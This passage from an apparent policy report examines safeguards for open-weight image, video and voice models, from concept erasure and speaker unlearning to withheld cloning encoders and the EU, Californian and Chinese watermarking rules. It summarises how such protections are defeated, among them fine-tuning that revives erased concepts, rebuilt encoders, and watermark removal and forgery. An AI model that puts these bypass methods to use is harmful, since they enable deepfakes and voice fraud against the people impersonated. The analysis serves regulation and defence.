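Newer methods hold up better against accidental recovery. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, noticed that fine-tuning leaves some parts of a model almost unchanged, and that these parts help restore the original behaviour. Their method keeps those parts fixed and erases the concept by changing other parts. They erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of a dog. The success rate of test prompts asking for a gun rose from 0 to 6 per cent, compared with a rise from 0 to 34 per cent without the precaution. Image quality stayed close to that of competing methods.

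Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a hardening step after unlearning that takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for an earlier technique. The step stopped unrelated fine-tuning from reviving erased artistic styles but only delayed the return of erased objects. Neither result shows that a model can withstand fine-tuning on the erased concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues say that no existing method of this kind offers a general guarantee against that.

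Other work does not test whether erasure survives changes to the model's weights. *TEA* (2026) presents an erasure method that withstands hostile prompts, but treats attackers who modify the weights as out of scope. A developer could cite such a paper accurately without knowing whether the erasure would hold after an open release, when users can modify the weights.

### Training that resists relearning

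Researchers have also tried to change a model's weights so that further training on the unwanted material makes little progress. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) was an early attempt. These methods need examples of the unwanted material, examples of ordinary material, and usually a simulation of someone trying to fine-tune the model.

Abdalla and colleagues do not use the simulation. Their training alternates between two tasks. The first trains the model on safe pictures so that it keeps its ordinary abilities. The second makes the model worse at reconstructing the unwanted pictures and moves its internal responses to them towards random noise. Changing the internal responses matters because a model can stop producing something while still holding the information needed to produce it.

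The team fine-tuned a protected version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on explicit images and checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The model still produced noisy or failed pictures when prompted for explicit content, but it could still learn a safe subject. An older method, IMMA, also blocked explicit images but badly damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. The protection was weaker for artistic styles. After about 600 steps, the model began to reproduce the training pictures, although it could not apply the style to a new subject.

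The protection may last longer than 2,500 steps, which is the longest test the team reported. But that much training would take only about an hour on one graphics processor, judging by the experiments of Creţu and colleagues, in which 1,500 steps of a similar kind took 36 minutes. The team's test also used only a few dozen explicit images, and the method protects against one concept at a time.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tested four other methods in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that the protection often failed when someone tried to adapt the model in a way the developer had not anticipated. A developer's own test will therefore tend to overstate how well its model is protected.

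Nearly all of this research concerns image generators from 2022, which are much smaller than current video models. Kamachee and colleagues say the same techniques should work on video, but no one knows whether they would protect a model like Wan without reducing its quality too much.

### What developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues also read the technical reports on the ten popular open video models. Only Wan's report mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, and only Nvidia's Cosmos report described testing for sexual output. None mentioned unlearning or resistance to tampering. None mentioned testing what the model could do after fine-tuning, although fine-tuned versions account for much of the misuse and some language model developers already run such tests.

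The researchers wrote to all ten developers. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had filtered data and tested for sexual content, without explaining how. Some developers may therefore have done more than they published, and the survey covered only documents in English. But when developers don't publish details, a regulator cannot tell which ones did careful work and which did none. Publishing details may also invite criticism that a silent competitor escapes.

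### Unsafe models already in circulation

The most serious objection to all three measures is that people can avoid a filtered model by keeping an older one or switching to a competitor's. Many kept using Stable Diffusion 1.x after version 2.0 came out.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that, besides deterring casual users with small obstacles, safe defaults prevent accidental harm and keep sexual tools from becoming ordinary. They add that early choices persist. The public image set LAION-5B appeared in March 2022, a researcher found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version was not released until August 2024. By then, developers had trained widely used models on the original.

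The work of restoring a removed capability deters casual users only if model hosts refuse to carry restored versions. Otherwise, one person can restore it and share the result with others.

A duty to filter would do little in its first months and more as older models fell behind, provided that most leading developers complied. Stable Diffusion 2.0 competed with a model three months older that did nearly everything users wanted, so they lost little by staying with the old one. When Flux offered clearly better pictures, people moved to it quickly. If one developer with comparable models stayed outside the law, much of the duty's benefit would disappear.

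### What a regulator could verify

An authority can test open weights directly because it can download the same file as everyone else, but the result depends on the prompts and the classifier it uses. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, ordinary prompts produced about 1 per cent unsafe images however contaminated the training data was, so an inspector who used only those prompts would have judged the filtered and unfiltered models equally safe. With four different classifiers, the measured rate for the same model ranged from roughly 9 to 19 per cent. A legal limit would therefore need to specify both the prompts and the classifier.

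A second test would measure resistance to fine-tuning. The authority, or a laboratory it trusts, could fine-tune the model within a fixed budget of computing time and then repeat the prompts to estimate *t*₁, the time needed to restore the capability. Someone other than the developer should design this test, because protections often fail against approaches the developer did not expect. A good result would not prove the model safe, since nobody can try every prompt or every kind of fine-tuning. For child abuse material, most testers would have to use harmless stand-ins, which may behave differently.

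An authority needs records of the classifier, its threshold, the categories it covered and the share of pictures deleted, because testing cannot show what the developer removed from the training data. It also needs a hand-labelled sample to measure how many unwanted pictures the classifier misses. If a set has *N* pictures, a share *p* is unwanted and the classifier finds a share *d* of those, then *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) unwanted pictures remain. Using this formula, Creţu and colleagues calculated that about 9,800 pictures of children were left in a filtered set that started with 2.3 million pictures, and more than 500,000 in one that started with 34 million.

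*Haste Makes Waste?* reports that developers of image models usually do not disclose such details, though it describes its own threshold and the threshold's effect in only a few sentences. The records would also let an authority compare a developer's account with its model's behaviour. If a developer reported that almost no explicit pictures remained, but its unaltered model drew realistic nudes on request, the authority would have good reason to inspect the training data.

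## Releasing a voice model without its cloning component

A voice model's ability to copy a stranger's voice can depend on a component called the speaker encoder. Developers can often leave it out of the release, which is easier than retraining the model or altering its weights. They can run the encoder on a set of approved voices and publish the numbers it produces for each voice with the generator, while withholding the encoder. Anyone can then produce good speech in the approved voices but has no ready way to add another.

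Developers of image generators rarely have the option of withholding a cloning component, because users add new faces with adapters, which require only the generator. Face-swap models have an identity component but are of little use without it. A speech generator released without its cloning component can still narrate audiobooks or answer a company's telephone in a few dozen fixed voices.

If a developer withholds the encoder, users can still clone a voice by fine-tuning the generator on one person's recordings. This takes more audio and skill than supplying a three-second clip.

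### Developers who kept the encoder

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released *MegaTTS 3*, an English and Chinese speech model, on 22 March 2025. It withheld the encoder "for security issues" and supplied prepared voices instead. Researchers who needed other voices could submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and ByteDance promised to publish the encoder's output for each clip after a safety check.

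In May 2025 the French research laboratory Kyutai (2025) announced that it would provide its cloning model "in a controlled way". In July it published Kyutai TTS 1.6B, which imitates the voice in a ten-second sample, but withheld the component that processes the sample, saying it wanted people to clone voices only with consent. Instead, it supplied hundreds of voices from public speech datasets and invited people to donate their own.

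Voices from public datasets also raise a consent problem, because volunteers who read sentences for a dataset agreed to share those recordings, not necessarily to let strangers generate new speech in their voices. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), which cloned voices from such datasets, acknowledged that a licence is not in itself consent to cloning and offered the synthetic recordings only for approved research. Kyutai's donors do consent expressly, by ticking boxes under its *Terms of Use*. Its *Privacy Policy* allows the laboratory to keep a donated recording for 15 years and the donor to withdraw at any time, but withdrawing cannot remove copies that other people have downloaded.

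Mistral AI, a French company, released its Voxtral speech model in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The public weights omit the encoder needed for cloning, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model. Mistral AI's own *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* lists 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants another to the company's hosted AI Studio. It gives no safety reason for the omission, but Mistral had an obvious commercial one, since it sells cloning as a service. Listeners preferred Voxtral's cloned voices to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4 per cent of comparisons, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. Mistral would lose little from a legal duty to withhold the encoder, and might welcome one that also bound its open competitors.

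Microsoft never released VALL-E 2, a cloning model from 2024, because of the risk of impersonation. When it withdrew the code for VibeVoice, which could also clone voices, it wrote that it had disabled the project until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible". Microsoft did not restore the code, but it continued to link to the weights of the smaller version, and Hugging Face still carried a copy of the larger one, *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, in August 2026. In December 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-Realtime, which came with ready-made voices.

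Other developers publish no weights. Inworld, an American company, released the code for its TTS-1 models in July 2025 but withheld the weights to limit misuse, according to the *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025). The developers of the Turkish cloning model *Alania-2* (2026) published only synthetic speech in designed voices that don't belong to any real person.

### Developers who released cloning in full

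Many open models include everything a user needs to clone a voice. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloning models, covers several, including XTTS, Fish-Speech and Spark-TTS. Coqui, the start-up that made XTTS, closed in early 2024, so a duty to correct misuse of the model would now apply to nobody. Resemble AI published Chatterbox with full cloning in May 2025 and relied on a built-in watermark as a safeguard.

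Developers who publish everything usually want others to reproduce and extend their work. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason and urges anyone building a product on the model to consider consent checks and watermarks. *TontaubeV1* (2026) presents a model for seven European languages and acknowledges that cloning enables fraud. The model comes with synthetic reference voices, but it can also imitate a recorded voice.

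Kyutai changed course within six months. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* describes Pocket TTS, a January 2026 model that can clone a voice from any recording on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Users must log in and accept conditions to download it from Hugging Face, and Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* prohibits cloning without "explicit and lawful consent". The same page links to a program that lets players talk to video-game characters who reply in their original voices. Those voices presumably belong to actors, and the software cannot verify whether they agreed to the cloning.

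| Model, developer and date | Released | Withheld or gated | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, Coqui, 2023 | Full cloning | Commercial use | The company sold commercial licences |
| VALL-E 2, Microsoft, June 2024 | Paper and samples | The model | Risk of impersonation |
| MegaTTS 3, ByteDance, March 2025 | Generator and prepared voices | Encoder | "Security issues" |
| Chatterbox, Resemble AI, May 2025 | Full cloning with a watermark | Nothing | Open access, with the watermark as a safeguard |
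| Kyutai TTS 1.6B, July 2025 | Generator and hundreds of voices | Encoder | Consent |
| TTS-1, Inworld, July 2025 | Code | Weights | Misuse |
| VibeVoice, Microsoft, August 2025 | Full cloning | Code, after 11 days | Use outside its stated purpose |
| VibeVoice-Realtime, Microsoft, December 2025 | Generator and ready-made voices | A way to add voices | Deepfake risk and faster speech |
| Pocket TTS, Kyutai, January 2026 | Full cloning | Login and acceptance of terms | None given for the change |
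| Qwen3-TTS, Qwen Team, January 2026 | Ten variants, five with cloning | Nothing | Community research and development |
| Voxtral, Mistral AI, March 2026 | Generator and 20 voices | Encoder | None given; cloning sold as a service |
| T5Gemma-TTS, April 2026 | Full cloning | Nothing | Reproducibility |
| TontaubeV1, September 2026 | Full cloning and synthetic voices | Nothing, but the developers' own licence applies | None given |
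| Alania-2, November 2026 | Synthetic speech | Weights | Listed with its safety measures |

### How long withholding lasts

ByteDance's restriction lasted about six months at most. By September 2025 an outsider had built a replacement for the missing encoder, and anyone could clone voices with MegaTTS 3 on a public demonstration page. The page's author thought other cloning tools were better but said this one worked well for some purposes.

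Cloning a voice may not require rebuilding the encoder. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes imitating real voices with SupertonicTTS, another model released without its encoder, and concludes that withholding it had "removed a convenience but not the capability". The paper argues for judging a partial release by what its published components already make possible. A law that only required developers to withhold the encoder would not address this kind of cloning. The law could instead require that nobody can clone an unapproved voice from the published files within a set amount of time and computing power, and an authority could test this on volunteers.

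Developers have sometimes withheld a cloning component when equivalent open models were already available. When Kyutai published its model in July 2025, it compared how closely several systems matched an English speaker's voice. Its own model scored 77.1, and CSM, an open-weight model from Sesame, scored 82.5. CSM made nearly twice as many word errors, but a fraudster could already get a close voice match from an open model. By January 2026, users could also download the cloning variants of Qwen3-TTS.

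A developer who withholds an encoder while others release theirs therefore prevents little abuse, which is a reason to bind all developers or none. Even a universal duty would probably prevent less abuse of voice cloning than of image models. Makers of intimate deepfakes moved to newer image and video models because the quality was better, but a phone scammer needs only a voice that sounds right on a poor line, which existing open models can already produce. The duty would matter more for languages that open models handle badly, and for future models that can hold a convincing conversation in someone's voice.

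### Training a model to refuse certain voices

A developer who publishes the encoder can still try to stop the model from copying particular people. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, introduced the first method of this kind, called speaker unlearning, for models that can clone people absent from their training data. They trained their own version of Voicebox, a speech model designed at Meta. If a user gives Voicebox a text but no recording, it produces speech in a random voice. The team used this to create training examples. The original model reads a text in a random voice, and a copy of the model learns to produce that result when its reference recording comes from a refused speaker. For everyone else, the copy keeps learning to imitate the reference. The training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors,

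*L* = *λL*(others) + (1 − *λ*)*L*(refused),

with *λ* = 0.2. The replacement voice has to vary because someone could reverse a fixed disguise, such as a change of pitch.

The researchers measured the similarity of two recordings by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Two real clips of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and clips of different people scored 0.09. After the model was trained not to copy ten people's voices, the similarity between those voices and its imitations fell from 0.708 to 0.169. For other voices, it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Listeners rated the resemblance to the ten voices at 1.28 on a five-point scale, down from 4.44. Retraining the whole model without the ten people's recordings barely helped, with a score of 0.687, because the model can copy voices that weren't in its training data.

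Later tests were less encouraging. The scores below are comparable within each row, but not always between teams, which used different measuring systems.

| Test | Refused voices | Similarity to refused voices, before → after | Similarity to other voices, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kim and colleagues, on Voicebox | 10 at once | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| The same method on F5-TTS | 10 at once | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
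| Kim, Kang and colleagues, on Voicebox | 3 in turn | 0.67–0.87 → 0.12–0.17 | 0.649 → 0.557 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, on StyleTTS2 | 1 | 0.88 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, on StyleTTS2 | 100 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.78 |

The second row comes from *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026), which applied the 2025 method to the open model F5-TTS. The method weakened the copying of refused voices much less than it had on Voicebox and did more damage to other voices.

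When requests arrive one after another, training a model to refuse a new person can undo an earlier refusal. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model was trained to refuse a second person, the similarity score for the first rose from 0.164 to 0.612. A company could retrain on the whole list each time, but it would then have to keep voice recordings of people who had asked it to forget them. The team's alternative changes only the weights that matter most for the new request and blocks changes that would undo earlier ones. In the longest test, the scores for all five people stayed below 0.18, and each request took about 3.5 hours on two graphics processors. The team did not test whether the refusals survive deliberate retraining.

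Refusing a long list of voices is harder still. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, measured the chance that the imitation of a randomly chosen permitted voice is closer to its original than the imitation of a refused voice is to its own. A perfect score is 1.0, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their best results were 0.95 for one refused voice, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. As the list grows, the refused voices overlap, and training the model away from one can push it towards another.

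One alternative to changing the weights is a filter that compares each reference recording with a list of refused speakers. At its standard threshold, the filter that Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested also replaced the voices of many people who were not on the list. Lee and colleagues offer a more precise method, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it produces speech. It needs only one recording of a refused speaker and no retraining. But users of open weights can leave out both the filter and the adjustment.

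Refusals built into the weights are harder to remove. Kim, Kim and colleagues retrained their protected model on about 15 minutes of audio from each refused person. The retrained model could imitate those people again but lost much of its ability to clone anyone else. One minute of audio per person was not enough to restore the voices. The result is reassuring for people who have posted only a short clip online, but it comes from one test by the method's inventors, and a fraudster could use another model.

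A list of refused voices also protects famous people much better than private ones. A developer can predict which politicians and singers impostors will imitate, and can find hours of their speech. The 2025 method used about 20 minutes of audio from each person. A young woman whose voice might be used to deceive her father would have to learn of each model before its release and trust every developer with recordings of her voice. A request made after the release would not change the copies already downloaded. Current methods also struggle to refuse even a hundred voices, so they would be unlikely to handle requests from a million people.

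### Consent checks

A consent check could protect private people without a list, because it applies to every voice. The simplest version is a statement by the user. Inworld's customers must confirm that they have the rights to a voice before cloning it. Alania-2's service requires a similar statement for instant clones, and its developers admit that nothing else prevents misuse of that feature. For its higher-quality professional clones, the speaker must also read a text live, and software compares the reading with the recordings, so a fraudster with an old voicemail would probably fail.

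Users of an open release can leave out a consent check, just as they can leave out a filter. Training the check into the weights would not solve the problem, because the model receives only sound, which does not establish whether the speaker is present or has agreed. A developer could train the model to accept only recordings that contain a spoken statement of consent, but a user could generate that statement with another cloning model.

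A developer can make a consent check binding on users of an open voice generator by withholding the encoder. Anyone who wanted a new voice would have to send a recording to the developer, who could require a live reading before returning the encoded voice. This works only until someone replaces the missing encoder. ByteDance's submission queue came close to this arrangement, but the company offered it for academic datasets and promised to check submissions for safety, not for consent.

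### What a duty to withhold would cost

Patients who are losing their speech have one of the strongest claims to an open encoder. *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (2026) draws on earlier attempts to rebuild the voices of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or weak, with large speech models such as the open Parler-TTS. Under a duty to withhold, a clinic could send a patient's recording to the developer once, receive the numbers that represent her voice and then run the generator on its own computers. She would lose some privacy, but she would not depend on a company that might close as Coqui did. The arrangement would suit a large company better than a university group, which may have no staff to verify patients and might stop offering new voices. It would also be less useful to a patient whose only recordings date from after her illness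 began, since her clinic may need to adjust the cloning process.

A dubbing studio usually has the actor's written consent and wants to reproduce their voice in another language. If only hosted services could clone voices, the studio would have to pay for each film and upload unreleased scenes. A large studio can negotiate confidentiality and price, but a small one working in a language the services do not support would have no good substitute.

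Researchers would lose access to the component they most need to study. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, the Hugging Face user twpc objected that withholding the encoder kept the community from fully studying the model and helping to find its weaknesses. Some research on protecting voices also requires cloning them without consent. For *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), an independent researcher cloned the voices of about 40 to 120 voice actors in each test to measure harms from wrongly attributed clones. The researcher acknowledged that the actors had not agreed, kept the clones private and published only overall rates. Such work is difficult to do through a service that checks consent, as services should for ordinary customers. An exemption for approved laboratories would allow most of it to continue, but it would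 put more copies of the encoder outside the developer's control, and a single leak would make the encoder available to everyone.

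## Duties to watermark what a released model produces

A developer who publishes a complete voice-cloning or face-swap model can still try to make its output recognisable as synthetic. The European Union, California and China now require developers or operators of generative AI to mark synthetic images, video and audio in a form that software can read. The mark helps only if somebody checks the content and whoever made the fake has not left the mark out.

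### Marks added after generation and marks in the weights

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the name of the generator and the date. It can carry a digital signature, which reveals any later change, but taking a screenshot usually removes the metadata. Because a watermark is built into the pixels or sound itself, as changes too slight for people to notice, it stays with the content when someone copies it.

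Developers of open models often add the watermark with separate code after the model has finished. In Chatterbox, Resemble AI's open cloning model, a second program writes the mark into the finished audio. Resemble AI says the mark survives MP3 compression and that its detector finds it almost every time. That is useful when honest people copy and convert files, but a fraudster can run the model without the second program.

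Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, put the mark into an image generator's weights instead. They first trained two networks together, one to hide a 48-bit message (a string of 48 ones and zeros) in a picture and the other to extract it after cropping, compression and similar changes. They then kept the extractor and fine-tuned the generator's decoder, the component that produces the final pixels, until the extractor found the same message in every image. The training minimises

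*L* = *L*(message) + *λL*(image),

where the first term measures errors in the extracted message, the second measures how far the pictures differ from the original model's, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The user then has no separate step to leave out. When the team cropped images to a tenth of their content, the detector still recognised more than 90 per cent of them, with a false alarm rate below one in a million.

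San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) did something similar for sound in *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models*. They watermarked their training recordings, and the model learned to reproduce the mark along with the sound.

### How a detector decides

A detector extracts 48 bits from a clip and counts how many match the developer's message. Suppose it flags the clip if at least 41 match. In an unmarked clip each extracted bit is in effect a coin toss, so the chance of 41 or more matches is

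*P* = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

where C(48,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48. This is about 3 in 10 million, so a platform that checked 10 million unmarked clips would expect about three false alarms. The developer has to confirm the coin-toss assumption on real recordings, because some extractors favour certain bits, which can raise the rate.

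Compression and editing cause the detector to misread some bits of a marked clip. The table gives the chance that the detector still flags the clip, assuming that it reads each bit correctly with the probability in the first column and that errors in different bits are independent.

| Chance of reading a bit correctly | Flagged if 41 bits must match | Flagged if 44 bits must match |
|---|---|---|
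| 95% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |
| 80% | 23% | 2% |
| 50% (unmarked clip) | 3 in 10 million | 8 in 10 billion |

Detection therefore collapses quickly. A recording that still has four-fifths of its bits intact usually passes as unmarked.

Open releases add a further difficulty because they come from many developers. If 1,000 developers each used their own message, a platform would have to compare every clip with all 1,000, and 10 million unmarked clips would produce about 3,100 false alarms instead of three. Raising the threshold to 44 would cut the false alarms to about eight, but the platform would miss more than half of the marked clips whose bits it reads with 90 per cent accuracy.

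### Tests under compression, re-recording and fine-tuning

Independent tests of audio watermarks have been discouraging. In *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine published schemes and tested them against 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations, ranging from ordinary signal processing to re-recording and processing by other AI models. No scheme survived all of them. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that compression by neural networks caused the most trouble, even for schemes trained to withstand it. Such compression can happen when nobody is trying to hide a watermark.

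Image watermarks also fail against people who try to remove them. The winners of a 2024 research competition removed 95.7 per cent of the marks with almost no loss of picture quality (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*).

Fine-tuning is the most important test of a watermark in open weights, and the result depends greatly on why someone does it. In *Stable Signature Is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a generator to remove its Stable Signature watermark, and its images lost the mark but looked as good as before. San Roman and colleagues fine-tuned their marked audio model without trying to remove the mark, and the detector still recognised more than 75 per cent of its output at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. That rate would mean 10,000 false alarms among 10 million unmarked clips. A mark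 in the weights can therefore survive ordinary adaptation by a hobbyist, but probably not fine-tuning by someone who wants to remove it.

People can also forge watermarks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns in *SB 1000* (2026), its analysis for legislators, that someone can add a watermark to a genuine picture by running it through a generator that otherwise leaves it unchanged. A politician's supporters could use this to make an embarrassing but real photograph look synthetic.

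### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older ones had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). Unlike article 5, which concerns sexual deepfakes, article 50(2) covers a cloned voice reading an ordinary sentence.

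The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to article 50, so a face-swap toolkit that anyone may download and alter has to mark its output. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. A face swap changes who appears in the video, so the toolkit's developer could hardly rely on this exception.

The European Commission (2026) confirms that the legal duty to mark outputs under article 50 applies only to providers of AI *systems*, so, as with article 5, it is unclear whether the article covers bare weights. If weights alone do not count as a system, the duty falls on whoever builds an app on the model, and nobody has it when a person sets up the model at home for private use.

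### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply with article 50. Its drafters came to ask less of model publishers. The first draft suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) only encouraged model providers to mark at the model level, to make compliance easier for companies that build on their models. Under the final Code, a system provider may rely on a mark built into someone else's model but remains responsible for the result, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

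This arrangement works for an identifiable app maker. A company that builds a paid dubbing service on an open voice model that does not watermark its output can add the watermark on its own servers, where customers cannot skip the step. The arrangement does nothing about people who download the same model and run it themselves.

Signatories normally have to mark content in at least two ways, with digitally signed and time-stamped metadata and with an invisible watermark. The marks must withstand both common processing and deliberate attempts to remove them. Signatories must also offer a detector, generally free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work with other companies' systems, for instance by embedding a publicly readable signpost in the content. A platform could then read the signpost and check only for the watermark of the developer it names, instead of checking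 for every developer's.

The metadata layer works poorly with open weights. A signature is trustworthy only while its private key stays secret, but a model that signs files on a user's computer would need the key there, and publishing the key would let anyone sign anything in the developer's name. Users could sign with their own keys, but a fraudster would have no reason to. The watermark is therefore the only layer an open release can supply by itself.

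By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers. They include Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral and Resemble AI, all of which have published open weights. Alibaba, Stability AI and Kyutai had not signed. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that its marking is adequate. Garina points out that common benchmarks do not yet exist, so providers will at first judge their marks by their own tests. The audio results give little reason to trust such tests, since the inventors of the nine schemes that failed had claimed they were robust.

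### California's SB 942 and SB 1000

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026 and at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers had to offer a free detection tool, let users add a visible label, and include a hidden "latent disclosure" in images, video and audio.

California rewrote the Act within two months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 removes both the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label. Anyone who creates a generative system that is publicly accessible in California must now comply, including a student who publishes a face-swap model. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation,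 so a month without marking could cost $150,000. Only government lawyers, such as the attorney general, can sue.

California's definitions also make it harder to argue that weights are not a system. The Act describes hosts as sites that offer the source code or model weights of a generative system, and from January 2027 it will restrict which systems they may knowingly offer.

The enacted text, available from CalMatters (2026), requires the hidden disclosure to include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, or a link to this information. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A mark trained into the weights by the Stable Signature method puts the same message into every image, so it can identify the model but cannot give the required time and date or unique identifier. Separate code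 can add those details, but a user can leave it out.

The provider must also offer a free tool for checking content. The Build, a software developer's blog, welcomed a clause that lets small developers direct users to somebody else's tool. But that tool must be accessible through the system's own user interface, and a weights-only release has no interface.

SB 1000 has separate rules for people who alter a model. An earlier draft required developers to end a licence when they learned that an identifiable licensee had disabled the marking. Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 do not let developers do this at will, and a group that included GitHub objected. The final version gives the developer 72 hours to either end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system, and to report back. If no satisfactory report arrives, the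 developer must inform the attorney general. Developers do not have to monitor anyone, so those who never learn who downloaded their weights have almost no duties under these rules.

On the same day, Newsom also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The ban could matter for companies that offer watermark removal. It will rarely affect someone who generates unmarked content at home, because there is no mark to delete and nobody sees what he does.

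### China's labelling measures

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and focus on online services. A company that offers synthetic images, video or speech to the public in China must add a visible or audible label. For speech, this can be a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The company must also include its name or code and a reference number in the file's metadata. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them.

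Platforms must look for the metadata and warn viewers when a file is, or may be, synthetic. A user can ask for a version without the visible or audible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge labels, or supply tools for doing so.

This system depends on companies that have customers and keep records, so it reaches open weights only indirectly. ByteDance and Alibaba must label what their public services in China produce, but that duty does not cover what a user in another country generates by running Alibaba's Wan model on a home computer, outside those services.

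### What "technically feasible" demands of a developer who publishes weights

Both the European and the Californian rules make allowance for technical feasibility, but they apply it differently. The European rule, article 50(2), requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty to mark has no such exception, so a European developer can argue that a stronger mark was impossible, but not that it was free to publish without one. In California, the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" apply to the whole requirement, so a developer could try to use them to justify having no mark at all.

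The blog The Build argues that no open release can contain a disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, because the owner of a downloaded model can always disable its marking. It concludes that either the feasibility clause excuses open weights entirely or publishing them in California is illegal.

A more sensible reading, between these two, is that a developer must publish a system that marks its output durably when people use it as supplied. SB 1000 requires the disclosure to be hard to remove from the *content*. The Act deals separately, in its rules on licensees, with whether a user can stop the model from adding the disclosure. Those rules would be pointless if a developer were already liable whenever a stranger disabled the marking.

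It remains unclear whether separate code is enough. Publishing generation code that adds a watermark by default takes little work, and Resemble AI has done it, so a developer who releases a cloning model with no watermark can hardly claim that marking was infeasible. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, as work on images and audio shows. But most of that work used research models, and a developer could reasonably object that nobody has demonstrated it for a large video generator or for a voice model that covers dozens of languages. No published method reliably survives deliberate fine-tuning, so neither law can sensibly require a watermark that does yet.

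Regulators would gain much more from watermarks in the weights than from watermarks added by separate code, because separate code marks only the output of people who have no reason to remove it. A mark in the weights also covers the casual user who wants to deceive someone but lacks the skill to retrain a model. It would help small modifiers too, since a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model in California now has the same duties as a company, and a mark inherited from the base model could meet part of them without any extra work. This is a good reason to impose the stricter duty on the few developers of base models. However, as with filtered training data, an offender could still choose an older model or one from a developer who ignores the law.

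### The victim of a phone scam

Suppose a fraudster calls a father in his daughter's voice, using an open model that marks its output. The father cannot hear the mark, so it helps him only if his phone or his telephone company runs a detector during the call. No law described here requires either to do so. California will require large online platforms to read marks, but its definition of such a platform excludes telecommunications services.

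A telephone company checking calls for watermarks would face harder conditions than a video site. Phone lines compress speech, and the detector has only seconds to work with and must test the call repeatedly. If it ran 300 tests during a five-minute call, at the false alarm rate of 3.1 in 10 million, it would wrongly flag about one genuine call in 11,000. That may be acceptable for a discreet on-screen warning but not for cutting the call off. Lowering the threshold to cope with the poor line would flag many more genuine calls.

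Detection during calls could also harm people who speak through synthetic voices because of motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy. Disability Rights California told legislators that labelling such speech misrepresents human communication as artificial and may reveal a disability. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology. After that, their marks must identify them as assistive technology. A developer who falsely claims the exemption risks a penalty of $50,000 a day. A bank that refused to deal with anyone whose voice was marked would still shut these customers out.

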